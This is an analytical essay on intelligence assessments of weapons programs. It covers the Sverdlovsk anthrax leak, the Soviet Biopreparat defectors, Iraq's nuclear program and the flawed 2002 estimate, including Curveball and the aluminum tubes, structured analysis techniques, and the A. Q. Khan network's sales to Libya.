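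The team also wanted to know where the victims had been when they were exposed. The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin, Meselson's wife, started with a list of names and addresses that the KGB had given a Russian legislator. She went door to door asking families where each victim had lived and worked. The team plotted the answers on a detailed satellite map and compared them with archived wind measurements, which major airports reported every three hours.

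Meselson and colleagues (1994) found in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military site to the city's southern edge. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, as far as 50 km away. The line was parallel to the northerly wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak.

*Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting*, an American study of methods for detecting outbreaks, uses a count of 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths in 43 days. The true number may be higher. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who put the deaths at about 105 and reports that the KGB destroyed most of the hospital records.

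Meselson recalls that the wind blew steadily in the right direction on only one day. Searching through weeks of weather records makes a chance match more likely, but this day also came just before the first illnesses. Contaminated meat could have caused a cluster of cases around one market, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had caused a line of human and animal deaths running downwind from a military laboratory.

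The map could not show what the laboratory had been doing. Meselson's team estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram of spores had escaped, little enough to have come from defensive research. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated as much as 10 kg, at least 10,000 times as much. The best evidence that Compound 19 was producing anthrax for weapons comes from people in the Soviet program, who said that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in the production plant's exhaust vent.

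Compound 19 belonged to the Defense Ministry, so even a full explanation of the accident would not have exposed Biopreparat. The Soviets closed the Sverdlovsk production plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk, under Biopreparat's civilian cover.

### What Pasechnik revealed

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris while visiting France in October 1989. According to his Irish Times obituary, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, he described a network of secret laboratories where several thousand scientists and technicians worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The program was far larger than Western intelligence had suspected. The Spectator (1993) was the first British publication to name him, in January 1993.

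Britain and the United States could not rely on Pasechnik's word alone, so they used his information to confront the Soviet leadership. Their ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. Internal Soviet papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that on 15 May Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a selective account of the program. They also show that on 1 August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, nevertheless told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." The papers strongly support Pasechnik's account, but Western governments did not have them at the time.

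The first British and American visits to Biopreparat sites took place in January 1991. By the visitors' later accounts, a test chamber at Obolensk, south of Moscow, had dents in its steel walls that suggested explosions. At Vector, a technician mentioned work on smallpox, which the institute's managers then denied. The hosts had an innocent explanation for everything, and much of the equipment could have had civilian uses. According to Hoffman, the visitors left even more suspicious that there was a massive weapons program.

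The program's secrecy broke down only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Another scientist defected from Pasechnik's old institute in 1992, and that September Russia admitted in a joint statement with Britain and the United States that the Soviet program had violated the convention. Further visits over the next two years supported what the British and American governments already believed. Russia never opened the Defense Ministry's three institutes, and satellites have recently photographed new construction at one of them, in Sergiev Posad, formerly Zagorsk.

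### Alibek's wider view and disputed claims

Kanatjan Alibekov, who later called himself Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in the fall of 1992. He had been Biopreparat's deputy director and had earlier run one of its largest production plants, so he understood how the organization worked as a whole. Kazakhstan's independence made it possible for an American team to check some of his claims. In 1995 the team visited Stepnogorsk and found a plant with an estimated capacity of 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days. The plant was built to produce that much in wartime, and its capacity is not evidence that the Soviets had a stockpile of that size.

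Alibek's best-known disputed claim is that the Soviets had prepared SS-18 intercontinental missiles to carry biological weapons. According to the University of Maryland slides, the claim does not appear in his debriefings, and American intelligence agencies do not believe such a weapon existed. The slides suggest that work on one began in the 1970s but stalled. He also argued that the Red Army used tularemia, a bacterial disease, against German troops near Stalingrad in 1942, an allegation the slides call spurious.

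Scientists' accounts of genetically engineered weapons also need to be treated with caution. According to the slides, the Soviets had tested such weapons and had them ready by 1990, but their entire stockpile consisted of older, unmodified weapons. If so, Pasechnik's defection gave the West at most a year of warning about the newer weapons and none about the older ones. Developing and producing a new vaccine usually takes much longer than a year, so the West almost certainly had too little warning to prepare one in time.

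### Mirror-imaging

Analysts who mirror-image treat their own government's reasons as common sense, so they see little point in looking for evidence that an adversary has chosen differently.

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and officials said publicly that the weapons had little military value. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that Western intelligence agencies then closed the desks that covered biological weapons, specialists retired or moved to other jobs, and budgets fell. In 1979, even after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, a senior British official called the threat nebulous. Davis blames a belief that only the size of the explosion mattered, so that a country with nuclear missiles would have no use for germs. He worked in British defense intelligence and helped debrief Pasechnik, so he is a well-informed witness, but his own specialty had suffered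 the cuts.

The assumption had some basis. Some Soviet officers, like the Americans, thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary, but they lost the argument to Smirnov and Ovchinnikov. Western analysts could therefore have understood what many Soviet generals thought and still failed to predict what the Soviet Union would do.

Soviet officials made the same kind of mistake about the United States. Davis writes that they could not believe it would be so foolish as to give up its biological weapons. When Soviet officials visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, the head of the delegation complained that the tour was superficial. KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still making such weapons. Zilinskas gives an example of how this belief could have survived contrary evidence. In 1970 an American military journal published an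 article about hypothetical weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have had official approval, so Soviet readers may have assumed that this one did too.

Until mid-1971 the FBI and the US Army also encouraged this mistake through a deception operation that included false reports of a continuing secret American weapons program. The University of Maryland slides call the operation "inconceivably stupid", but note that none of the available Politburo documents mentions the false reports. Soviet scientists and officers who wanted money for their own program had enough reason to believe in an American one even without them.

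### Was the evidence too weak for anyone?

The rival explanation for the Western failure is that a biological weapons program leaves so few signatures that even a suspicious analyst would have missed Biopreparat. Probability theory helps to separate the two explanations. If O is the odds that a program exists, new evidence changes them to:

O′ = O × L

L is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the program existed than if it did not, and O is the starting odds that the program exists. Mirror-imaging, the assumption that Moscow reasons as Washington does, lowers O, and weak signatures keep L close to 1. The table uses invented numbers for two analysts, one of whom makes that assumption.

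| Analyst's starting probability | After seeing a large dual-use plant (L = 1.5) | After hearing a well-placed insider (L = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 72% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |

The photograph barely changes either analyst's view, so their assumptions matter far more than the evidence. The insider persuades even the doubter that a program probably exists. Mirror-imaging therefore distorts analysts' judgment most when the observable signs of a program are weak.

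By the 1980s American agencies had stopped mirror-imaging, so the decade provides a rough test of whether it had been the main obstacle. If it had, the agencies should have been able to find Biopreparat once they became suspicious. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency publicly accused Moscow of running an offensive program too large to have any peaceful justification. The agencies were right that the Soviets were cheating, but Wampler and Blanton conclude that the accusations still understated the program. Weak signatures therefore better explain why the agencies missed its scale.

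Mirror-imaging better explains the intelligence failure of the 1970s, when the agencies were hardly looking. Analysts found the signs of trouble at Compound 19 only after a newspaper had reported where to look. Specialists on biological weapons might have noticed them sooner, but even they would probably have found only a suspicious military site and missed the civilian network of more than 40 facilities.

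Smithson argues in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that analysts can also look at political factors that shape which germs a country chooses, how it runs its program and how it plans to use the weapons. That could have helped in the Soviet case, since Ovchinnikov's rise and the sudden official enthusiasm for biotechnology were partly visible from abroad. But a government that wanted better medicines would also have promoted biotechnology.

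### How to weigh an insider

Pasechnik's evidence was so valuable because he had run one of the institutes and knew what its equipment was for. But even insiders this senior had large gaps in their knowledge. The scientists whom Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed lacked the clearance to know how the military planned to use the weapons and could offer only educated guesses. Many thought the target was China. Pasechnik had never read the memorandum in which Ovchinnikov reportedly proposed the program and knew its contents only from friends. Interviewers therefore need to ask how a source knows each thing he reports. Alibek was a strong witness on Biopreparat's factories, but his account of the Battle of Stalingrad is weak evidence because the battle took place before he was born.

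Alibek corroborated Pasechnik's account, though not entirely independently. The two had held different jobs and defected three years apart, and visitors could inspect some of the places they described. But the Americans who questioned Alibek already knew Pasechnik's story, and a defector may infer from the questions which answers his interviewers want. A new detail that they could later confirm on site was therefore stronger evidence than agreement with what they already believed. Confirming one claim also does little to support another that the source learned in a different way. For example, the existence of the plant at Stepnogorsk is almost no evidence that the SS-18 missile was meant to carry biological weapons.

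Defectors usually want something, such as asylum, money or a new career. By 1998 Alibek was working for Battelle, an American research contractor, and testifying to Congress about biological threats. His book came out the following year. He stood to benefit if the threat seemed large, though this does not make his claims false. Analysts can check such claims by comparing a defector's first interviews with later public statements. A dramatic claim that appears only in the later statements, as the SS-18 story apparently did, deserves more suspicion.

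A defector's knowledge also starts to go out of date the day they leave. Soviet leaders had been discussing since 1986 how to get rid of their stockpiles before foreign inspectors could see them. Between 1989 and 1991 they removed the stocks and the machines for filling bombs, while advanced research continued. An honest account from October 1989 would therefore have overstated the Soviet arsenal two years later. On Iraq, Western agencies later had to assess both a real insider, Hussein Kamel, and a fabricator known as Curveball.

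## Iraq, 1981–2004

American intelligence missed most of a large Iraqi nuclear weapons program before the Gulf War of 1991, and then, before the invasion of 2003, reported nuclear, biological and chemical programs that no longer existed. The first mistake helped cause the second, because analysts were determined not to be fooled again.

### An obsolete method

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research site. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who seems to have led the Iraqi program, later told inspectors that the raid had pushed Iraq into secret uranium enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235 until the material can fuel a bomb. This account suited Iraq because it made the program look like a response to an attack. Two of those inspectors, Davis and Kay, wrote in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992)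 that Iraq's original plans for Osirak were still unknown.

Iraq tried several enrichment methods but put most of its effort into electromagnetic separation. This method sends charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two land in different places. The United States had used it for the Hiroshima bomb and largely dropped it soon afterward because it was slow and used enormous amounts of electricity. Western analysts did not expect anyone to revive it. But Iraq had plenty of spare hydroelectric power, and modern computer controls made the machines more reliable than in the 1940s.

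Export controls focused on specialized parts for newer enrichment methods such as the gas centrifuge. Any research laboratory could obtain the equipment for electromagnetic separation, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) pointed out that no other enrichment method was so fully described in the scientific literature. Iraq bought large iron parts from Europe in a rough form that aroused no suspicion and finished them at home. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities should have alerted anyone.

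Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Tuwaitha because Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But they checked only the nuclear material that Iraq declared, and Iraq developed its separation machines elsewhere on the same site. The IAEA could request special inspections but never had. It also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies.

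In November 1990 the American agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program. This estimate appears in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. Davis and Kay estimate that the program in fact employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The physicist André Gsponer (2001) claims to have worked out in 1979 that Iraq had chosen the electromagnetic method. If so, Iraq was interested in the method before the Israeli raid, but he published the claim only after the program had come to light.

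### Bombs, a defector and a convoy

Early in the Gulf War, an American plane that had been diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. American planners thought the site might make missiles or centrifuges. After the attack, reconnaissance showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of the building. The Americans concluded that the site was important and destroyed it in heavy raids, along with an identical plant at Ash Sharqat.

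After the war the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and longer-range missiles. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to carry this out with the IAEA. The first nuclear inspectors arrived in May 1991 and found that Tarmiya could not have been a missile or centrifuge plant. During their visit an electrical engineer fled Iraq and described a huge electromagnetic separation project, which explained why more than a hundred large transformers fed a single building at Tarmiya.

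In June, observers saw trucks moving large round objects that could have been parts of magnets. Iraqi guards kept the inspectors out of one storage site for three days, and it was empty when they got in. On 28 June the inspectors arrived without notice at a military compound in Fallujah. Some climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Others drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them. Iraq then admitted to the enrichment program, though it still denied wanting a bomb. In September a team led by Kay found bomb-design records in Baghdad, and the Iraqis held the team in a parking lot for four days.

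It is hard to say how close Iraq was to a bomb. Tarmiya had room for 70 separators, which could have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, but only eight were running when the war began. Iraq declared that the plant had produced about 600 grams, enriched on average to 4%, whereas a bomb needs many kilograms enriched to around 90%. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* lists a similar amount from Tuwaitha. Davis and Kay's article put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material. In July 1991 the Los Angeles Times reported that knowledgeable people believed Iraq would have tested a bomb before the year ended.

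The newspaper's date was almost certainly too early for electromagnetic separation. But Iraq had also begun a crash program, described in a 1995 IAEA report, to extract weapons material from its reactor fuel. The plan could have shortened the time to a first bomb, but the agency found that Iraq had not diverted any of the fuel.

UNSCOM's inspectors used intelligence from member governments and could, in principle, go anywhere without notice. The rules for other countries changed more slowly. In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites, and the main supplier countries agreed to control many dual-use goods, including equipment for electromagnetic separation. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, which requires countries that accept it to declare far more of their nuclear research and manufacturing. It also lets inspectors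 visit undeclared places at short notice and take swabs that may pick up traces of enriched uranium. The protocol is voluntary, so a government with a secret weapons program can refuse to join.

### Hussein Kamel's two messages

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industry, defected to Jordan. The Iraqi government expected him to talk and began to disclose more. On 20 August it showed UNSCOM inspectors more than a hundred trunks and boxes, many full of documents on past weapons programs, at a farm said to belong to Kamel's family. Iraq also admitted that it had produced about 30,000 liters of biological agent before the Gulf War, some 30 times as much as American agencies had thought possible.

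Two days after the visit to the farm, Kamel spoke to UN officials in Amman for about three hours, according to UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* (1995). He said that he had ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons and that the biological, missile and nuclear weapons were gone too. Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003) quotes him as adding that Iraq had kept blueprints and molds for missiles.

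Kamel's defection therefore showed that Iraq had hidden far more than anyone knew, but he testified that the weapons no longer existed. American officials put much more weight on the concealment. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney named Kamel as a source for the claim that Iraq had resumed its nuclear effort, although Kamel had been dead for six years. *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed*, by the American media watchdog FAIR, publicized the interview shortly before the invasion.

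Postwar investigators found that Kamel had been largely right. There were reasons to doubt him, since he had directed much of the concealment himself and could not report on events after he left Iraq. But he had no obvious motive to protect Saddam, whose men killed him when he returned in 1996.

### The estimate of October 2002

For most of the 1990s, American intelligence agencies saw no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. In 1997 they judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but they did not know whether it had begun. They lost their best source of information when the inspectors left in 1998. During 2002, analysts remembered how badly they had underestimated Iraq and worried that they might face another surprise like that of 1991.

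In September 2002, as the Bush administration argued for confronting Iraq, a senator asked for a National Intelligence Estimate within three weeks. Such estimates usually take several months. The table's judgments come from the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). The finding on drones comes from the WMD Commission, and the other findings come from the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion.

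| Subject | Estimate, October 2002 | Postwar finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most agencies: Iraq is rebuilding its program and will probably have a weapon by 2007–2009 | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq has weapons and mobile production plants | Stocks destroyed in 1991–92; no mobile plants |
| Chemical | Renewed production; probably 100–500 tons in stock | No large stocks; no credible sign of renewed production |
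| Missiles | Ranges above the UN limit of 150 km | Correct |
| Drones | Probably meant to spread biological agents; the Air Force disagreed | Wrong |

The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and moderate confidence in their estimate of when it would have a nuclear weapon. They also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's programs. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors when they returned to Iraq in November 2002, told Arms Control Today that he had warned against equating "not accounted for" with "existing".

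The CIA published a shorter, public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), three days after the classified estimate. The Senate's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* found the key judgments in the two papers almost identical. But the public version omitted the classified estimate's opening words, "We judge that", and stated the same claim as fact. The WMD Commission attributed such changes to the agencies drafting the two papers separately and then trying to reconcile them.

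### Rockets or centrifuges

The main evidence for a revived nuclear program was Iraq's attempt to buy more than 100,000 high-strength aluminum tubes, which the agencies learned of in early 2001. Iraq said they were bodies for an 81-millimeter rocket. The CIA thought they were rotors, the spinning cylinders inside a gas centrifuge, which separates uranium atoms by weight.

The CIA argued that the tubes' alloy, precision and price all exceeded what a rocket needed. The tubes were not ideal for centrifuges, but they resembled older designs that Iraq had built without much foreign help, and Iraq might have settled for what it could make. The Army's conventional weapons experts supported the CIA, saying the tubes would make poor rocket bodies, but their two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the rocket Iraq already had.

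The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, had published those dimensions in August 2001. The tubes matched the existing rocket exactly, including wall thickness, and Iraq had declared in 1996 that it used the same alloy. They were too narrow and too thick for rotors, and Iraq had built a much better centrifuge before 1991. The order would have supplied at least 100,000 centrifuges, far more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run. Iraq had paid up to $17.50 per tube, less than the $19.27 an American manufacturer quoted the department for a less precise one. The department thought demanding such precision was a common mistake among inexperienced engineers copying a foreign design.

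In September 2002 a CIA officer proposed obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. It treated Iraq's explanation that they were for rockets as a cover story, so it took even evidence supporting that explanation as a sign of deception.

The Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, because of other purchases and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Niger. Those reports came from forged documents, one of which mentioned "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", a date that fell on a Friday. The IAEA recognized the documents as forgeries as soon as it examined them. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both the tubes as evidence and the conclusion that Iraq had restarted its program.

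The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets. It had difficulty explaining why Iraq had also accepted less precise tubes made at home, but attributed this to haste and fear of senior officials. Kay, the group's first head, had helped expose the hidden program of 1991. According to Albright (2003), a former weapons inspector, Kay's statements about the tubes in October 2003 contrasted sharply with what he had said a year earlier.

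### Curveball

The judgment on biological weapons rested mainly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He had sought asylum in Germany, and from January 2000 the Defense Intelligence Agency passed on almost 100 reports from his interviews with German intelligence. He described trucks that carried equipment for making biological weapons and said he had been present at an accident that killed several coworkers. Mobile plants seemed logical because they would have been a good way to evade inspectors.

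The Germans would not let the Americans question Curveball, saying that he refused to speak to Americans and knew no English. An American officer who met him once, in May 2000, found that he spoke excellent English and was badly hung over. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not try to check his background because it saw its role as only passing on the reports. Satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the trucks used. CIA analysts suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure put up to deceive the satellites.

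The National Intelligence Estimate attributed the claim to multiple sources, but three of the four had supplied only one report each. American intelligence had declared one of those three a fabricator that May, and another took back his story after the war. Allied services had also shared reports without identifying the sources, so governments that agreed were sometimes relying on the same person.

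In the fall of 2002 a German intelligence officer warned a senior CIA official that Curveball was unstable and possibly a fabricator. The official says he passed the warning to the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, shortly before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN in February 2003. McLaughlin does not remember this conversation. Powell had not heard of the doubts when he used Curveball's claims in his speech.

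After the invasion, American troops found two trailers that the CIA took for mobile weapons plants. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen. Travel records showed that Curveball had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident, and the CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004. One CIA analyst who had argued that Curveball was lying was told to leave the agency's weapons center. In 2011, Curveball admitted to a newspaper that he had made up the story.

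### Better analysis or less pressure

In a letter quoted by the Arms Control Association, the WMD Commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments. It blamed poor collection, unchecked sources and a reasonable assumption that had hardened into a presumption. In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), the political scientist Robert Jervis accepted many of these criticisms but doubted that fixing the faults would have produced the right answer. He thought better analysts would still have concluded that Iraq probably had active programs, but with much less confidence.

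Jervis's argument depends on the truth having been so strange that in 2002 it was more natural to suppose that Saddam was hiding weapons. Saddam had secretly destroyed his weapons without keeping proper records and then obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed it, which resulted in years of sanctions. Only a handful of his advisers knew about some of his decisions to end the programs. Saddam later told an American interrogator that he had not wanted Iran to see how weak he was.

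This argument is persuasive for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, which Iraq had a long record of concealing. It is weaker for the nuclear program, because the State Department's analysts reached a more accurate judgment from the same evidence. Lower confidence could also have mattered, because a government might go to war if it is 95% sure of a threat but wait for inspectors if it is 60% sure.

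Joshua Rovner puts more weight on politics in *Fixing the Facts* (2011). He argues that leaders who have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy need the agencies' support, and that they can apply pressure indirectly. The agencies' judgments on Iraq became much more certain in 2002, when the White House was seeking support for its policy. The WMD Commission found no analyst who said that political pressure had changed a judgment, but analysts may not notice its influence or may be unwilling to admit it. An Energy Department analyst told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding its program. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* notes that the commission's mandate also kept it from investigating how policymakers had used the intelligence.

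Jervis replied that governments that opposed the war, including those of France and Germany, also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. He added that the CIA resisted the administration's claims of a close link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, although the pressure there was at least as strong. The timing of the evidence also supports his view, since Curveball's reports began in 2000 and the CIA decided in 2001 that the tubes were for centrifuges.

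Pressure is therefore a poor explanation for why analysts suspected Iraq, but it may explain why they became so certain and were slow to reconsider. UN inspectors carried out hundreds of inspections in the months before the invasion. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence of a revived nuclear program, but the American agencies did not revise their estimate.

The intelligence may also have mattered less to the decision for war than either argument implies. Paul Pillar, who oversaw the agencies' joint assessments of the Middle East at the time, puts most of the blame on American leaders. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), a blog post about his argument, notes that, according to the estimate, Iraq was unlikely to attack the United States unless the United States invaded.

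### New rules for analysts

In December 2004 Congress created a director of national intelligence and required the agencies to have their analysis checked for whether it was independent and how it treated alternatives. Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), former senior officers, argued in their review *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* that intelligence would improve only if everyday practice changed.

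Many of the new rules concerned sources. The CIA began giving analysts more detail about where its reports came from, and agencies that supplied human sources for a National Intelligence Estimate had to verify that those sources were reliable. Standards issued in 2007 required analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider other explanations. Under these rules, the 2002 estimate would have had to state that its claim about mobile laboratories depended almost entirely on one man whom the Americans had never been able to question.

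Analysts also had to explain uncertainty more clearly. They now distinguish the probability that a judgment is true from their confidence in the evidence behind it. A 2015 revision of the standards gave numerical ranges for common expressions: "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested this scale on 924 people online. When the text gave no numbers, readers' interpretations fell within the official range 32% of the time. Putting the range in brackets after each expression raised this to 66%, but a separate table that readers had to click on helped little.

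### Does a matrix reduce bias?

The agencies also encouraged structured techniques, which make analysts set out their reasoning step by step. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by CIA officer Richards Heuer. Analysts list every plausible explanation, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and look for the explanation with the least evidence against it. This should counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that supports what one already believes.

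Here is a small matrix for the aluminum tubes, using evidence available in 2002:

| Evidence | Rocket bodies | Centrifuge rotors |
|---|---|---|
| High-strength alloy | Consistent | Consistent |
| Exact dimensions of Iraq's existing rocket | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| More than 100,000 tubes | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Little secrecy about the purchase | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Very precise manufacture | Partly inconsistent | Partly inconsistent |
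| Iraq said they were for rockets | Consistent | Consistent, as a cover story |
| Iraq had hidden nuclear work before | Consistent | Consistent |

The evidence counts more heavily against the aluminum tubes being for centrifuges than for rockets. The alloy, Iraq's explanation and its history of concealment are consistent with both uses, so they don't help decide between them, although the CIA had relied on the alloy and the history. The tubes' precision fits neither use well, because they were more precise than rockets seemed to need but less precise than Iraq's earlier centrifuges.

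The matrix does not show how much each inconsistency should count. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that the tubes are for centrifuges, which is odds of 4 to 1. If an exact match with the rocket is ten times as likely if the tubes are for rockets as if they are for centrifuges, the odds fall to 0.4 to 1, or about 29%. But an analyst who thinks Iraq copied the rocket's dimensions as a disguise might judge the match only twice as likely, and would still be 67% sure of centrifuges. Heuer's method also does not require analysts to include base rates. And it cannot identify the true explanation if nobody lists it, as might have happened with Saddam's behavior.

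Experiments have given the technique little support. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) asked 24 people to assess the causes of an explosion on the American battleship *Iowa*. The technique reduced confirmation bias, but only among participants with no professional experience in analysis.

Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or work without it. Those who had learned it did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. Martha Whitesmith (2019) found that it did not reduce the share of participants who showed the bias.

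In a study of 50 analysts, probably drawn from the same group, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami (2018) also compared those who used the technique with those who had no set method. The analysts estimated probabilities for a problem with a calculable answer. Those who used the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. The researchers got much better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. Averaging helps most when people make different mistakes, so it would have helped less with analysts who all trusted Curveball.

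## The Khan network, Libya and Syria, 1987–2008

Iraq developed its enrichment machines largely on its own, which took years and thousands of people. From 1987, a few other governments avoided much of that work by buying the technology from Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment program.

Khan had worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch supplier to Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. He equipped Pakistan's plants with parts from European firms, then used many of the same contacts to sell centrifuges abroad. Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006) lists Iran, North Korea and Libya as his customers.

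### A program for sale

The Khan network divided Libya's centrifuge order among several suppliers, so no single company had to make a whole centrifuge. A factory in Malaysia machined aluminum parts, workshops in Turkey supplied motors and electronics, and a firm in South Africa built pipework to carry uranium gas between the centrifuges. Middlemen sent many of the goods through Dubai, where export controls were weak. To a customs officer, the goods would have looked like ordinary industrial equipment. A Malaysian investigation, summarized by OODA Loop, traced the Libyan deliveries to a 1997 meeting in Istanbul between Khan and Libyan officials, and found that German, Swiss and British businessmen and engineers had taken part.

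A government that buys designs and tested parts can skip much of the research, the stage when other countries usually get their first warning. In the earlier invented example, a program with five years of research and three of production left the defender a response margin of one year. If the adversary buys most of the research and finishes the rest in one year, the weapon arrives at year 4. Detection at year 2 then gives two years of warning for a response that takes five, so the margin falls to −3 years.

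This assumes that the buyer can make the parts work. Buying also creates its own signatures, because suppliers, shippers and middlemen all know something about the order, and any of them may talk.

### How the network came to light

The first clues were technical articles on centrifuges that Khan published in the late 1980s, which may have served as advertising, according to *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005). Western agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran, but did little to stop it. In 1995, after Hussein Kamel's defection, Iraq handed over papers that included a 1990 memo about an offer of help from Khan. Iraq had suspected the offer was a trap, Pakistan called the memo a fraud, and the inspectors could not settle the matter.

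The Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation, described intelligence that by early 2000 placed Khan at the center of an international network. In 2000, American agencies learned that centrifuge shipments were going to Libya. They later found that the network had also sold Libya a nuclear weapon design.

In October 2003 the German-owned ship *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya when American and European officials had it diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. Libya had already approached Britain in March about giving up its weapons, but the seizure made it hard for Libya to deny that it had an enrichment program. The WMD Commission considers the seizure a critical factor in Libya's decision to open up its weapons programs. On 19 December Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February, and Pakistan's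 president pardoned him.

### What inspectors found in Libya

Libya let inspectors in within weeks, which allowed the WMD Commission to compare the American estimates with the actual programs:

| Subject | Estimate before December 2003 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear equipment | Centrifuge technology and uranium bought abroad | Largely correct, with some surprises |
| First nuclear weapon | Possible as early as 2007 | Unrealistic |
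| Mustard agent | At most about 100 tons | About 24 tons |
| Chemical bombs | About 1,000 | More than 3,500 bomb casings, all unfilled |
| Biological weapons | Probably at least small-scale research | No evidence of a current program |

The agencies correctly identified what Libya had bought but overestimated its ability to use it. Until 1999 analysts had regarded Libya as inept, without the scientists or industry for a serious program. After learning of the purchases, they took two years to move the earliest date for a Libyan bomb from 2015 to 2007. The estimate assumed continued foreign help, and the CIA warned of serious technical problems. But the estimate gave only the earliest date Libya could have a weapon and included no probability that it would get one.

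The commission blamed the error partly on the available intelligence, which included a great deal about purchases but very little about whether Libyan engineers could assemble a working plant. It still judged the case mostly a success because the intelligence helped persuade Libya to disarm. That seems fair for the operation as a whole, though a government that had relied on the 2007 date might have felt forced to act much sooner.

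In 2008 the IAEA found that Libya's own account was also incomplete, leaving out some of its dealings with suppliers. But according to Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, the omissions did not point to any attempt to keep a weapons capability.

### The cost of watching

An agency that has penetrated a smuggling network can stop the next shipment or keep watching to learn who else is involved. An early arrest might have removed one middleman, warned the rest and exposed the informants. Waiting let American and British intelligence map much of the network and catch Libya while the parts were still in transit.

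Meanwhile, Khan's customers kept receiving goods. Libya obtained its bomb design in late 2001 or early 2002, more than a year after the Americans had learned of the centrifuge shipments. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked his country in 1975 and 1986 not to act against Khan, so that the agency could follow him. If so, the policy of watching Khan began before he had sold anything to Iran.

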